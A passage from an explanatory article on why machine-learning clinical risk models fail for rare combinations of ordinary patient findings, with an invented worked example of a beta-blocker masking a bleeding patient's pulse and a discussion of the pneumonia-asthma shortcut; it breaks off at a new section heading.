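# Latent failures in machine-learning medical software that appear only when patient data combines in rare ways

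## What is a failure that appears only in a rare combination of patient data?

Hospitals and clinics use software that estimates from a patient's data how likely the patient is to have or develop a condition. Older programs do this with rules written by people, but much of the newer software uses a learned model, whose rule for turning inputs into an output comes from past cases. Such a model can work well for almost everyone and still give a wrong output when a finding from the current visit occurs with a particular medical history, if the past cases included very few patients with both. The fault is present from the day the software is released, but nobody sees it until such a patient arrives.

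Experiments and clinical reasoning provide stronger evidence that such faults exist than incident records do. As of October 2026, no manufacturer appears to have publicly traced a machine-learning model's error to a rare combination of patient data, so the example patient below is invented.

### How a learned model arrives at its output

In traditional decision-support software, experts write the rules, such as showing a warning if a doctor orders drug B for a patient who takes drug A. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019) contrasts these rules, which have known authors and ideally rest on evidence, with machine learning, where the program's behaviour depends on its training data.

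Most applications use supervised learning, which requires past records with a known outcome, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Machine Learning (ML) in Medical Devices* (2020), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) briefing for its patient advisory committee. Developers collect records from many patients. Each record holds inputs, such as age, pulse, blood pressure and current medicines, and the outcome, such as whether the patient turned out to be bleeding. A fitting program starts with provisional weights, the numbers that set how strongly and in which direction the inputs move the output. It computes an output for each record, compares the outputs with the known outcomes and adjusts the weights to reduce the total error. It repeats these steps until further adjustment brings little or no gain.

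Some learned models store their patterns as cut-off values instead of weights. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built such a model for sepsis from many decision trees and fitted its first version to 8,134 samples. Both weights and cut-offs come from the records of a group of patients called the training population. Fitting reduces the total error across those records, so large groups of patients dominate the result. If a hundred thousand records contained a dozen unusual patients (both figures are invented), errors on those dozen would barely affect the total.

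When a clinician later uses the software, its output depends on the findings from the current visit, the patient's recorded history, and weights learned from other people's data. This works as long as the patient resembles those people in the respects that matter. Challen warns that accuracy suffers when the training data does not adequately represent the patient, for reasons that can include different demographics, a different stage of disease, or even a different scanner.

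### An invented patient

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with abdominal pain. She is bleeding internally. Her systolic blood pressure is 88, which is low, but her pulse is 76 beats a minute, which is normal. For a year she has taken a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart and that doctors prescribe for high blood pressure, heart rhythm disorders and migraine prevention, among other uses. The hospital uses a machine-learning model that estimates the risk of serious deterioration from vital signs, age and the medication list, and alerts staff when the risk passes a set level. The model estimates that her risk is low, so it does not alert them.

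None of these facts is strange by itself. Some healthy young adults have blood pressure that low, most people have a normal pulse, and beta-blockers are common drugs. *The non-haemorrhagic vagal response to trauma* summarises the textbook classification of blood loss, in which the pulse rises as a patient loses up to 30% of their blood, and this keeps the pressure up. Beyond 30%, the pulse rises further but can no longer compensate, and the pressure drops. A young patient whose pressure is low because of bleeding should therefore have a fast pulse, and one with low pressure and a normal pulse probably just has naturally low pressure. If the training population followed this pattern, the fitted weights lower the estimated risk whenever the pulse is normal. That is right for nearly all young patients, but in this woman the beta-blocker has held the pulse down.

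Clinicians know this problem from other settings. According to *The role of beta-blocker drugs in critically ill patients*, an expert consensus statement, a faster heart rate is the body's main way of maintaining blood flow in early septic shock, and long-term treatment with beta-blockers may blunt this response. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients* reports that age and drugs such as beta-blockers can mask a fast pulse in older people who are losing blood, so ambulance crews may judge them stable and give them too low a priority. Neither source deals with a bleeding 24-year-old, but it is fairly safe to infer from how beta-blockers act that they could mask a fast pulse in her too.

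The example also overstates how reliably the pulse indicates bleeding. Almost one-third of bleeding patients show no rise in heart rate, according to *Scoping Review on True and Relative Bradycardia in Trauma*, and doctors described severe blood loss without a fast pulse as early as the First World War. Real training records would include some of these patients, so a model fitted to those records would count a normal pulse as weaker evidence against bleeding than the textbook pattern implies. A beta-blocker makes the pulse even less reliable. The invented case follows the textbook pattern to make the mechanism easier to see.

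### The terms, applied to her case

Two inputs interact when the effect of one on the outcome depends on the value of the other. For example, pulse and beta-blocker use interact because a normal pulse implies something different about bleeding when the patient takes a beta-blocker. This meaning is broader than the one in pharmacy, where an interaction usually means two drugs affecting each other.

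A rare combination is a set of input values that are each common but seldom occur together in one patient. For example, a young patient may have low blood pressure and a normal pulse while taking a beta-blocker. Each such combination may appear once in thousands of visits, but there are many of them. Twenty yes-or-no inputs allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, and a training set of ordinary size contains few or no examples of most of them.

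A rare combination of patient data can cause a failure when the facts in it interact, meaning that the effect of one fact on the patient's risk depends on another. A model that has learned from common patients will then estimate the risk wrongly, and the records contain too few patients with the rare combination to correct the error. Without an interaction, each fact adds a fixed amount to the risk, so the model can estimate those amounts from common patients and add them up correctly even for someone unlike anybody in the records.

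A subgroup is a set of patients who share stated characteristics, such as "under 30 and taking a beta-blocker". Someone has to define a subgroup before a model's performance in it can be measured, and test data often lacks the necessary labels. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in X-ray models in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They use "hidden stratification" to describe data with unrecognised subsets, in which a model may perform badly even when its average performance looks good. One model detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall. After a radiologist sorted the test images by fracture type, the researchers found that the model detected only 90.0% of the subtle fractures, which made up 38 of the 643.

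A latent failure is a fault that is present in the software from release but goes unnoticed until certain inputs occur. In the hypothetical hospital, the model may have run with this fault for two years and produced tens of thousands of correct outputs before the fault affected the 24-year-old.

### Errors that look similar

Random error is the easiest to confuse with a latent failure, because a single missed patient looks the same in both cases. A blood pressure cuff may give a wrong reading that a second measurement would correct. Outcomes also vary by chance. If a model gives each of a hundred patients a 2% risk and two of them deteriorate, its estimates were correct for all hundred, including those two. Random errors occur in both directions and largely cancel out over many patients, whereas in the beta-blocker case the estimate is too low whenever the combination occurs in a bleeding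 patient. A series of similar patients can show which kind of error occurred, but it may be hard to collect.

Drift is a change in patients, records or care after release that alters how well a model performs. FDA's glossary of digital health terms describes data drift as a change over time in the inputs that a deployed model receives, but its examples also include differences between the development data and the clinic that may exist on the first day. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish a shift in the inputs from concept drift, where the relation between the inputs and the outcome changes. The latent failure can occur without either change. The patient's hospital could treat the same mix of patients as the hospitals that supplied the training records, in the same way and with the same equipment, and the model would still be wrong about her.

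Drift can, however, reveal an old fault. If doctors began prescribing beta-blockers to many more young adults, the model would miss more bleeding patients than before. Staff would notice the decline, but the fault would have existed since the model was first fitted.

A conventional programming bug is code that does something other than what its designers intended. For example, an import routine might cut off the medication list after the tenth entry, so that the beta-blocker never reaches the model. An engineer can find the faulty line, correct it and show that the program now meets its specification. In the learned model's failure, every line of code may be correct, because the fault is spread over weights that are jointly wrong for a small set of patients. Bugs can also be latent until an unusual combination of inputs triggers them. Nobody at the bedside could tell the two kinds of failure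 apart, because in both cases a patient on a beta-blocker receives a falsely low risk estimate. To distinguish them, an investigator has to check which inputs the model received.

Some models perform poorly across a large group. FDA's 2020 briefing cites studies in which software for classifying skin lesions matched board-certified dermatologists on light skin but did worse on darker skin. A test can reveal this serious failure if the developers include enough patients with darker skin and report their results separately. The invented model might pass every test of that sort, because no single characteristic is enough to find a failure in a rare combination. It could be accurate in young patients as a whole and in users of beta-blockers as a whole, most of whom are older, because the few young patients who take beta-blockers hardly affect either average. The difference between the two kinds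 of failure is a matter of degree, since each added characteristic makes the group smaller.

### Why a fixed model repeats the error

The FDA calls an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input. A second patient with the same age, readings, history and medicines would therefore get the same falsely low risk at any hospital that runs the same version. A doctor who had missed such a bleed once would probably check the medication list the next time. A locked model's weights do not change in use, so overruling it for one patient does not change its output for the next.

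Because the error repeats, an investigator who has the exact inputs and the same version of the software can reproduce it at will, then change one input at a time and watch the output. This is hard to do with a human misjudgement.

Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, often picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. This randomness is not yet important among regulated devices, because FDA does not appear to have authorised any that use generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

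### Which software counts as a medical device

Much clinical software falls outside device regulation. In the United States, decision-support software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. It must not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and monitoring equipment. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and single test results. It must give recommendations that support a professional's decision, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for them. A program that warns of known interactions between two drugs can meet all four.

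Urgency affects whether FDA considers software a device. Software is a device if it analyses a patient's data to detect a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis, and raises an alarm, or if it scans hourly pulse and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration. FDA reasons that a clinician who must act at once has too little time to check the basis of the output. It applies the same distinction to risk scores. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for a program that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does oversee one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The alert in the invented emergency department would be a device. In the European Union, the Medical Devices Regulation governs such products, and the AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems.

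The Congressional Research Service reports that FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology; Afdideh and colleagues give more than 1,500 for the same month. Nearly all are locked, meaning that the model does not change after release. Every AI-enabled software product that FDA had cleared or approved by October 2020 was locked, and Afdideh and colleagues still describe marketed devices as generally locked. Regulation encourages this, since FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. In Europe, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the paperwork and cost of a new assessment often lead manufacturers to keep a static model on the market.

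A manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which lists future modifications and the tests each must pass. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of Fibresolve, software that helps to diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, updated their locked model under such a plan. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. Patryk Dabek of Washington University and colleagues found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

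## How can a model handle each fact correctly and the combination wrongly?

The error that a fitting program reduces is usually an average loss over the training records. The loss is the penalty for the model's output on a single record. For a model that estimates risk, developers usually take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what really happened. A patient with an estimated risk of 10% who stays well adds a loss of 0.11, and one who deteriorates adds 2.3. With n patients, the program minimises

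average loss = (loss for patient 1 + loss for patient 2 + … + loss for patient n) / n

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes equal weighting of records as common practice for clinical prediction models. Each of the n records counts for 1/n, however dangerous the patient's condition.

Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, argue that this makes poor performance in rare patients inevitable. They open with what they describe as the real case of a 23-year-old woman whose lungs failed after she took the antibiotic Bactrim for acne. The hospital's early-warning system never issued an alert. They blame its training records, in which lung failure came mostly from sepsis, pneumonia and trauma. That explanation is plausible, but they report no inputs or outputs from the system that would confirm it.

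They overstate their mathematical argument. Each adjustment to the weights follows the gradient, which is the sum of a contribution from every record, and they state that the rare patients' contribution can never exceed a small fraction of the common patients'. This cannot be true at the end of training, when the adjustments stop because the two contributions cancel and so are equal in size. Rarity also does not cause a bad fit by itself. If a model has a weight that affects only the rare patients, training can set it to suit them without changing the predictions for anyone else. The error arises when the model has no such weight, or when something holds that weight near zero.

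### The invented patient in numbers

The bleeding 24-year-old on a beta-blocker can serve as an example of both. All the figures for her are invented. They describe a model for adults under 30, so age needs no term of its own:

log-odds = −4 + 1.5 × (low blood pressure) + 2 × (fast pulse) + 0.3 × (beta-blocker)

Each bracket is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The log-odds is the natural logarithm of risk / (1 − risk), and the formula risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts it back to a risk. The model is additive because each finding changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, regardless of the other findings.

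The patient has low blood pressure, a normal pulse and a beta-blocker, so the model gives her log-odds of −4 + 1.5 + 0.3 = −2.2, a risk of 10%. Suppose the true relation adds another 2 when low blood pressure and a beta-blocker occur together, which is the weight of a fast pulse, because the drug is masking one. Her true log-odds are then −0.2, a risk of 45%. The hospital has set the alert at 20%, so the model's estimate of 10% doesn't trigger it.

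| Findings (pulse normal unless stated) | Model's estimate | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Beta-blocker | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Low blood pressure | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Low blood pressure and fast pulse | 38% | 38% |
| Low blood pressure and beta-blocker | 10% | 45% |

If the combination occurs in 1 visit in 5,000, then 100,000 training visits contain about 20 examples. About nine of those 20 patients deteriorate, but the model's estimate of 10% implies only two. Correcting the estimate to 45% would lower the loss by about 0.41 per patient, or 8 in total, which is 0.00008 when averaged over all 100,000 visits. Even patients with none of the findings have an average loss of about 0.09, so the correction would reduce the average loss that training minimizes by less than a thousandth.

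Adjusting the existing weights cannot correct this error without causing others. Adding 2 to the weight for low blood pressure would correct this patient's estimate, but it would also raise the estimate for everyone else with low pressure and a normal pulse from 7.6% to 38%. If the records include 3,000 such visits by patients who take no beta-blocker, the change would increase the loss on those visits by about 730 and reduce the loss on patients like this one by only 8.

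The error also does not show in the fitted model's averages. An additive model of this kind is a logistic regression. When a developer fits one without a penalty, the predicted and observed numbers of deteriorations match exactly within every group defined by a single yes-or-no input. The model predicts seven too few deteriorations across the 20 visits, so it must predict seven too many among the other patients with low blood pressure. Spread over 3,000 or more patients, the excess is less than a quarter of a percentage point each, too little to notice in the weights.

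### How leaf sizes and penalties block the correction

A decision tree can represent the combination without any special term, because it asks one question after another:

```
low blood pressure?
├─ no  → (further questions)
└─ yes → fast pulse?
         ├─ yes → 38%
         └─ no  → beta-blocker?
                  ├─ no   (3,000 visits) → 7.6%
                  └─ yes  (20 visits)    → 45%
```

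Each end point, or leaf, outputs the share of its training patients who deteriorated. Developers often set a minimum number of visits per leaf. If the minimum is 50, the program cannot add the last question, because one answer would lead to a leaf with only 20 visits. All 3,020 visits stay in one leaf with about 237 deteriorations, so the patient's estimate is 7.8%, lower than in the additive model. Reordering the questions does not help, because any path that isolates her combination ends in the same 20 visits.

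If the tree receives blood pressure as a number, it may partly isolate the high-risk patients. Among beta-blocker users, it could raise the cut-off until the leaf held 50 visits, including 30 from patients whose pressure is not really low and whose risk is 2.4%. The leaf's average risk would be about 19%, just under the alert level.

The minimum keeps the tree from treating chance results in small groups as real patterns. Nine deteriorations in 20 visits are compatible with a true risk anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, and a data set with many inputs contains many groups that small. Among 1,000 groups of 20 visits, all with a true risk of 7.6%, about 15 would show a rate of 25% or more by chance, and a tree without the minimum would raise false alerts for the patients in all 15. A developer who sees only the 20 records cannot tell whether the patient's combination carries a higher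 risk or is another chance result.

A penalty does similar work in an additive model. The developer can add an interaction term, g × (low blood pressure) × (beta-blocker), for which the correct value of g is 2. Twenty inputs allow 190 such pairs and 1,140 triples, however, and fitting them all freely would pick up a lot of noise. Many developers therefore have the program minimise

average loss + λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

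where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this rule a weight leaves zero only if a small step lowers the average loss faster than the penalty rises. For g, the average loss falls at a rate of 7 missing cases / 100,000 visits = 0.00007. If λ is 0.0001, g stays at exactly zero and the patient's estimate stays at 10%. The weight for low blood pressure survives the same penalty easily, because the 3,000 visits alone give it a rate of 0.0017, about 25 times higher.

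Azhir and colleagues propose multiplying each patient's loss by a weight for clinical importance. A weight of 10 on each of the 20 visits would raise the rate for g to 0.0007, enough to overcome the penalty. But somebody would have to know about the combination before assigning the weight. Weighting would also add no new visits, and any chance event among the 20 would count tenfold. Azhir and colleagues warn that too much weight on rare cases can harm performance on common ones, and they leave the choice of weights to a consensus process among clinicians, patients and others.

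### What each type of model does where records run out

If the training data contains no patients with low blood pressure who take a beta-blocker, every common type of model still produces an estimate for such a patient, but each type derives it differently.

An additive model adds up contributions that it has learned from other people. Its general form is

log-odds = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

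and the sum exists for any set of inputs. When the inputs interact, the sum leaves the interaction out and gives no sign of having done so.

Boosted trees are a sequence of small trees, each of which the program fits to the errors that the earlier ones left:

log-odds = starting value + leaf value from tree 1 + … + leaf value from tree m

A patient with a new combination still lands in an existing leaf of every tree. If each tree splits only once, the total is additive, and this patient gets the same 10%. If the trees split several times, she shares leaves with patients who fall on the same side of the splits that were useful enough to include, mostly people with low pressure who take no beta-blocker. The output is flat beyond the last cut-off, so a systolic pressure of 40 may get the same value as one of 80. *TabularMath* (2026) shows this limit on numerical problems built from school arithmetic,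 where tree ensembles could not exceed the largest value in their training data and answered at most 0.2% of questions outside the training range correctly. Those tests did not involve patients, but the flat output follows from how trees work.

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. The most common kind, the ReLU unit, outputs max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of what comes in. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, set out the consequence: the network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region its output before conversion to a probability is a plain linear formula, Vx + a. A single unit is enough to show what happens in the invented case:

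max(0, low blood pressure + beta-blocker − 1)

Suppose a network has a unit that outputs 1 when a patient has both of two findings and 0 otherwise, and a weight of 2 on this unit gives the correct estimate for a patient with both. If no training record contains both findings, the unit is never active during training, so the data cannot change its weight. The weight keeps its random starting value, or a penalty shrinks it towards zero. Two networks that differ only in their starting values could then have identical average losses but give that patient different estimates.

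With 20 records, the data affects the unit, but only weakly. Yang and colleagues cite theory and experiments in which, under the conditions studied, networks favoured simple features and sometimes ignored complex ones that predicted better. A combination is a more complex feature than either of its parts, so this tendency would probably make the correction harder to learn.

### Why a confident score is no sign of safety

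A confidence interval around the 10% estimate of the patient's risk of deteriorating would probably be narrow, because the weights for low blood pressure and beta-blockers come from thousands of visits and would hardly change with a different sample of patients. But the calculation assumes that the weights can be added together, which is wrong in her case.

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence in a ReLU network can grow with distance from the data. Multiplying all of a patient's inputs by an ever larger number eventually moves them into a region of the network that they never leave. The network applies a single linear formula in that region, and its output keeps rising or falling. If the log-odds rise by 1 for each unit of distance, ten further units multiply the odds by about 22,000. The probability of one outcome therefore approaches 100% for almost any starting point, under a condition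 that nearly every trained network meets. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards does not solve this.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. It could apply to a laboratory value entered in the wrong unit, but not directly to yes-or-no facts such as taking a beta-blocker. Networks can also be designed to avoid high confidence far from their training data. Hein and colleagues showed that networks built from units that respond only near particular training points assign nearly equal probability to every class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to an ordinary network and proves that this class comes to dominate as the inputs move away from the data. These methods protect against distant inputs, but the 24-year-old is not a distant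 input, because each of her values is ordinary.

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, used real patient data to test whether models are less certain about kinds of patients missing from their training data. They trained several kinds of model to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care, using 21,139 stays from a Boston hospital and 38,072 from hospitals across the United States. They left out certain groups, such as patients with epilepsy, thyroid disorders or planned admissions. They measured the difference in certainty with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen patient from the missing group gets a higher uncertainty score than one from a group included in training, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Of the missing groups, the uncertainty scores separated only newborns, who differed most from the other patients.

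In another test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one randomly chosen input by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most of the models became more confident as the value became more implausible. The exceptions included two methods that measure how unusual the inputs are instead of how uncertain the prediction is, but these also missed most of the clinical groups. The study examined whether confidence can be used to identify unfamiliar patients, so its results don't establish whether the predictions for those patients are wrong. A model may be rightly confident about a new group if its members deteriorate for the same reasons as everyone else.

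One common remedy is to fit several models, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This works if the models differ in the relevant respect. In the invented case, five additive models fitted to five samples of the records would all give the patient about 10%, because none has an interaction term. *CURA* (2026) reports the same weakness in language models that predict a patient's death within seven days. A single model, an ensemble and a method that randomly switches off parts of the network all gave most patients an uncertainty close to zero. *CURA*'s proposed method spread the uncertainty scores out and made them match the errors better, so developers can reduce overconfidence, at least across patients as a whole.

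Other methods are supposed to become less certain away from the data. A Gaussian process, for example, treats the unknown relation as one of many possible curves. Its uncertainty grows with distance from the known points, at a rate that depends on how smooth the curves are assumed to be. TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a newer type that developers train in advance on many artificial tables. It takes a hospital's whole training table as input, along with the new patient, and doesn't need to be fitted to that table first. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, explain that TabPFN's uncertainty depends closely on how its developers designed the artificial tables.

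They compared Gaussian processes with TabPFN on mathematical and engineering problems. Gaussian processes often gave better uncertainty estimates when data was scarce. One exception was a buckling problem with some categorical inputs, 40 training points and little noise, where the Gaussian process gave very narrow ranges that often missed the true value, and TabPFN did better. A paper titled *TabPFN* (2025) examined predictions outside the training range and found Gaussian processes badly overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value less than 72% of the time for a straight line and less than 9% of the time for a quadratic curve. None of these problems is clinical, but the results suggest that the uncertainty a model reports where it has no data depends mainly on assumptions made beforehand.

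Even a good confidence score has a limit, if the plan is to act on the confident outputs and send the rest to a doctor. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, use a simple bound. If a model is correct for a share p of patients, and the software answers for a share c, then

accuracy among the answered patients ≤ p / c (and never more than 100%)

because sorting the outputs cannot create correct ones. They asked language models to name the disease from a list of a patient's findings, using published cases. Eight small models put the right disease first in at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases. If the software answered only the most confident 10%, its accuracy could not exceed 46%, however well the confidence scores worked. The models' stated confidence was also far too high for these patients.

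### Whether larger models and datasets remove the problem

More data solves the invented case. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained a family of models called Comet on the records of 118 million patients. Most of the researchers work for Epic Systems, the health-records company that runs the database. If 1 in 5,000 of those patients had the combination, the records would contain 23,600 examples, and neither a minimum leaf size of 50 nor a penalty of ordinary strength would keep a model from learning it.

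Comet takes a patient's history as a sequence of events and simulates what might come next. Waxler and colleagues trained versions with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones predicted better. Across 78 tasks, Comet generally matched or beat task-specific models they had built. In its simulated years, pairs of medical events occurred together about as often as in the patients' real records. This is the best evidence that scale helps with combinations, though it covers only how often pairs occur. A model could produce the right number of young patients with low blood pressure who take a beta-blocker and still misjudge how many of them are bleeding. However, for patients on treatment for high cholesterol, the largest Comet did worse than the task-specific models on every diagnosis tested, and Waxler and colleagues could not explain why.

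The number of examples also falls quickly as combinations grow. If the danger depends on one further fact that is true of 1 patient in 100, independently of the others, only 236 of the 23,600 examples remain. With another such fact, about two remain. A larger dataset provides enough examples of longer combinations, but beyond some length there are still too few.

Researchers have tested larger models mostly on rare outcomes and rare diseases, not on rare combinations of common inputs, so this evidence is indirect. It does show whether average gains reach patients with few examples in the data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) compares versions of one model with 160 million, 1 billion and 2.4 billion parameters. For kidney cancer in American patients, the AUROC (the chance that a patient with the outcome ranks above one without it)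 rose from 84.4% to 86.0% and then 87.5%. The share of cancers that the model found while wrongly flagging only 1% of healthy patients rose from 21.8% to 25.7%, then fell to 21.2%. Between the two larger versions, this share fell for three of the seven diseases tested and rose for four. Some of these changes are small enough to be chance, but a better overall ranking does not guarantee that the model detects more patients at the alert threshold.

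How developers train a model may matter as much as its size. A model like Comet estimates an event's probability by counting the simulated futures in which it occurs, which is difficult when it occurs in few of them. *EveryQuery* (2026) compares a model of this kind with one that answers a direct question about an event. The simulating model did worse on rarer events in one of three hospital datasets. The question-answering model did better on rarer events in all three, which suggests that rarity does not always reduce performance.

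*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) gives the broadest comparison on health records, covering regression, boosted trees, neural networks and tabular foundation models. The foundation models did best with about 1,000 training patients, but their gains levelled off sooner than those of other neural networks, which had caught up with or overtaken several of them by about 10,000 patients. When the researchers kept the training set at 10,000 patients and made the outcome rarer, until only about 20 patients had it, every type of model generally got worse.

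Some of the foundation models base their predictions on similar patients retrieved from the records. When an outcome is rare, most of the retrieved patients do not have it. Something similar would probably happen to the bleeding 24-year-old, because a patient who matches her on nineteen of twenty inputs looks like a close neighbour even if the one that differs is the beta-blocker. The researchers trained the search to favour inputs that matter for the outcome and to include more patients who had it. Where the outcome was rarest, this improved a measure of how well the models pick out affected patients by about 12% in relative terms. The improvement was smaller where the outcome was more common, and the search still needs examples to learn which inputs matter.

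In the rare-disease test by Jiang and colleagues, the accuracy gap between less rare and ultra-rare diseases narrowed considerably with model size. The small models were roughly nine to 25 times as accurate on less rare diseases as on ultra-rare ones. When it reasoned before answering, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, put the right disease first in 49.5% of less rare cases and 22.4% of ultra-rare ones, a factor of about two. The gap may be even smaller in stronger models that the test did not include.

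Switching to another type of model may help less than adding data. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 99,492 records of hospital patients with diabetes and found that the AUROC differed by 0.262 between demographic groups. They checked several types of model and concluded that such failures come from the data. Their dataset was about the same size as the one in the worked example, yet it left some groups with poor predictions even though demographic groups are far larger than the example's 20 visits.

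Most hospital datasets are far smaller than Comet's, and many of the conditions they record are rare. According to *Bridging Data Gaps of Rare Conditions in ICU* (2025), 383 of the 587 conditions in MIMIC-III, a widely used intensive-care database, affect fewer than 1 patient in 2,000. The database covers about 46,000 patients, so each of these conditions appears in at most 23 of them, and dividing those patients by age or medication leaves even smaller groups. Measurements also varied more among patients who shared a rare condition than among those who shared a common one, so the same number of records gives a less certain estimate for a rare condition.

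## How do the training population and its care produce misleading patterns?

A model trained on thousands of relevant records can still give an unsafe estimate. Hospital records show what happened to patients after clinicians tested and treated them, so a model fitted to those records estimates the risk for patients who receive that care. If a doctor uses the estimate to decide whether to give the care, the estimate can be badly wrong even though the pattern behind it is real. Researchers call a pattern a shortcut if it predicts the outcome in the training data without reflecting the patient's condition.

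### The pneumonia study

In a well-known example from the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify patients with pneumonia whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less than a hospital stay and is usually more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models that predict whether a hospital patient with pneumonia will die.

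The data came from 78 hospitals in 23 US states and covered stays that ended between July 1987 and December 1988. Of the 14,199 adults who met the study's criteria, about 11% died. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, asthma and other long-term illnesses, vital signs, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. For each finding, the database kept the most abnormal value from the first 48 hours. Some inputs may therefore have been recorded after a doctor would have to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home.

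The researchers fitted the eight models to data from 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included logistic regression, a neural network, a method that compares each patient with the 400 most similar past cases, and a program that learns if-then rules. For each model, the researchers selected the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival and counted how many had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The eight models' error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other, whether the researchers selected 10% of the patients or 60%.

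*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the rule learner in more detail. One of its rules predicted low risk for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen pressure was above 47.5. To make wrong "low risk" predictions rarer, the researchers gave them up to 80 times the weight of wrong "high risk" predictions. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the program classed 1,521 of the test patients as low risk, and 15 of them had died, which met the team's target of about 1%.

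None of these tests could show whether the low-risk patients would have been safe at home, because every patient in the data was in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues point out that the models had really learned to predict a low risk of dying in hospital. Cooper and colleagues state that they had to assume that a patient who is very unlikely to die when treated in hospital is also very unlikely to die when treated at home.

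### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reported that a rule learner had found, in one dataset, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A doctor who sent patients with asthma home because of the rule would remove the treatment that had lowered their risk.

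None of the 46 inputs recorded intensive care, so the models could not separate its effect from that of asthma. Adding such an input would not have solved the problem, because a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient does not yet know what care the patient will receive.

The asthma rule does not appear in the papers from the 1990s. The account of it comes from Caruana, who worked on the original comparison. But he and his colleagues also fitted a new model to the same 14,199 records and found the pattern again.

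People noticed the asthma rule because they could read it. The neural network was the most accurate model and a strong candidate for a clinical trial. Its AUROC on one of the project's datasets was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, but its lead was only about 0.02 on the dataset of 14,199 patients. The team considered the network too risky to use on patients because they assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too.

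The researchers would not have ruled out the network over the asthma pattern alone. They could have retrained it without the patients who had asthma, or removed asthma from the inputs. They could also have relabelled every patient with asthma as having died, although this would have confused intensive care with death. But they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home.

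The team used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could correct this by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive. Deleting the asthma input might have left part of the pattern in place, because wheezing was another input and patients with asthma often wheeze.

The new model from 2015 adds up a separate curve for each input and a separate grid for each of ten pairs of inputs, which the program chose from 1,035 possible pairs. It ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.84, and people could still inspect every part of it. In this model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the estimated risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommended further investigation before changing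 the model. The rules learned in the 1990s had revealed one unsafe pattern, but nobody noticed the chest-pain pattern then because the rule learner had produced no rule about it, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The asthma case shows how care can create a misleading pattern around a single common fact, and a developer can find the error by checking the weight for asthma. Care could also create a misleading pattern around a rare combination. If doctors gave especially intensive care only to pregnant women with asthma, the misleadingly low risk would come from the interaction between pregnancy and asthma, and checking the weight for either one would not reveal it.

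### When clinicians' actions are inputs

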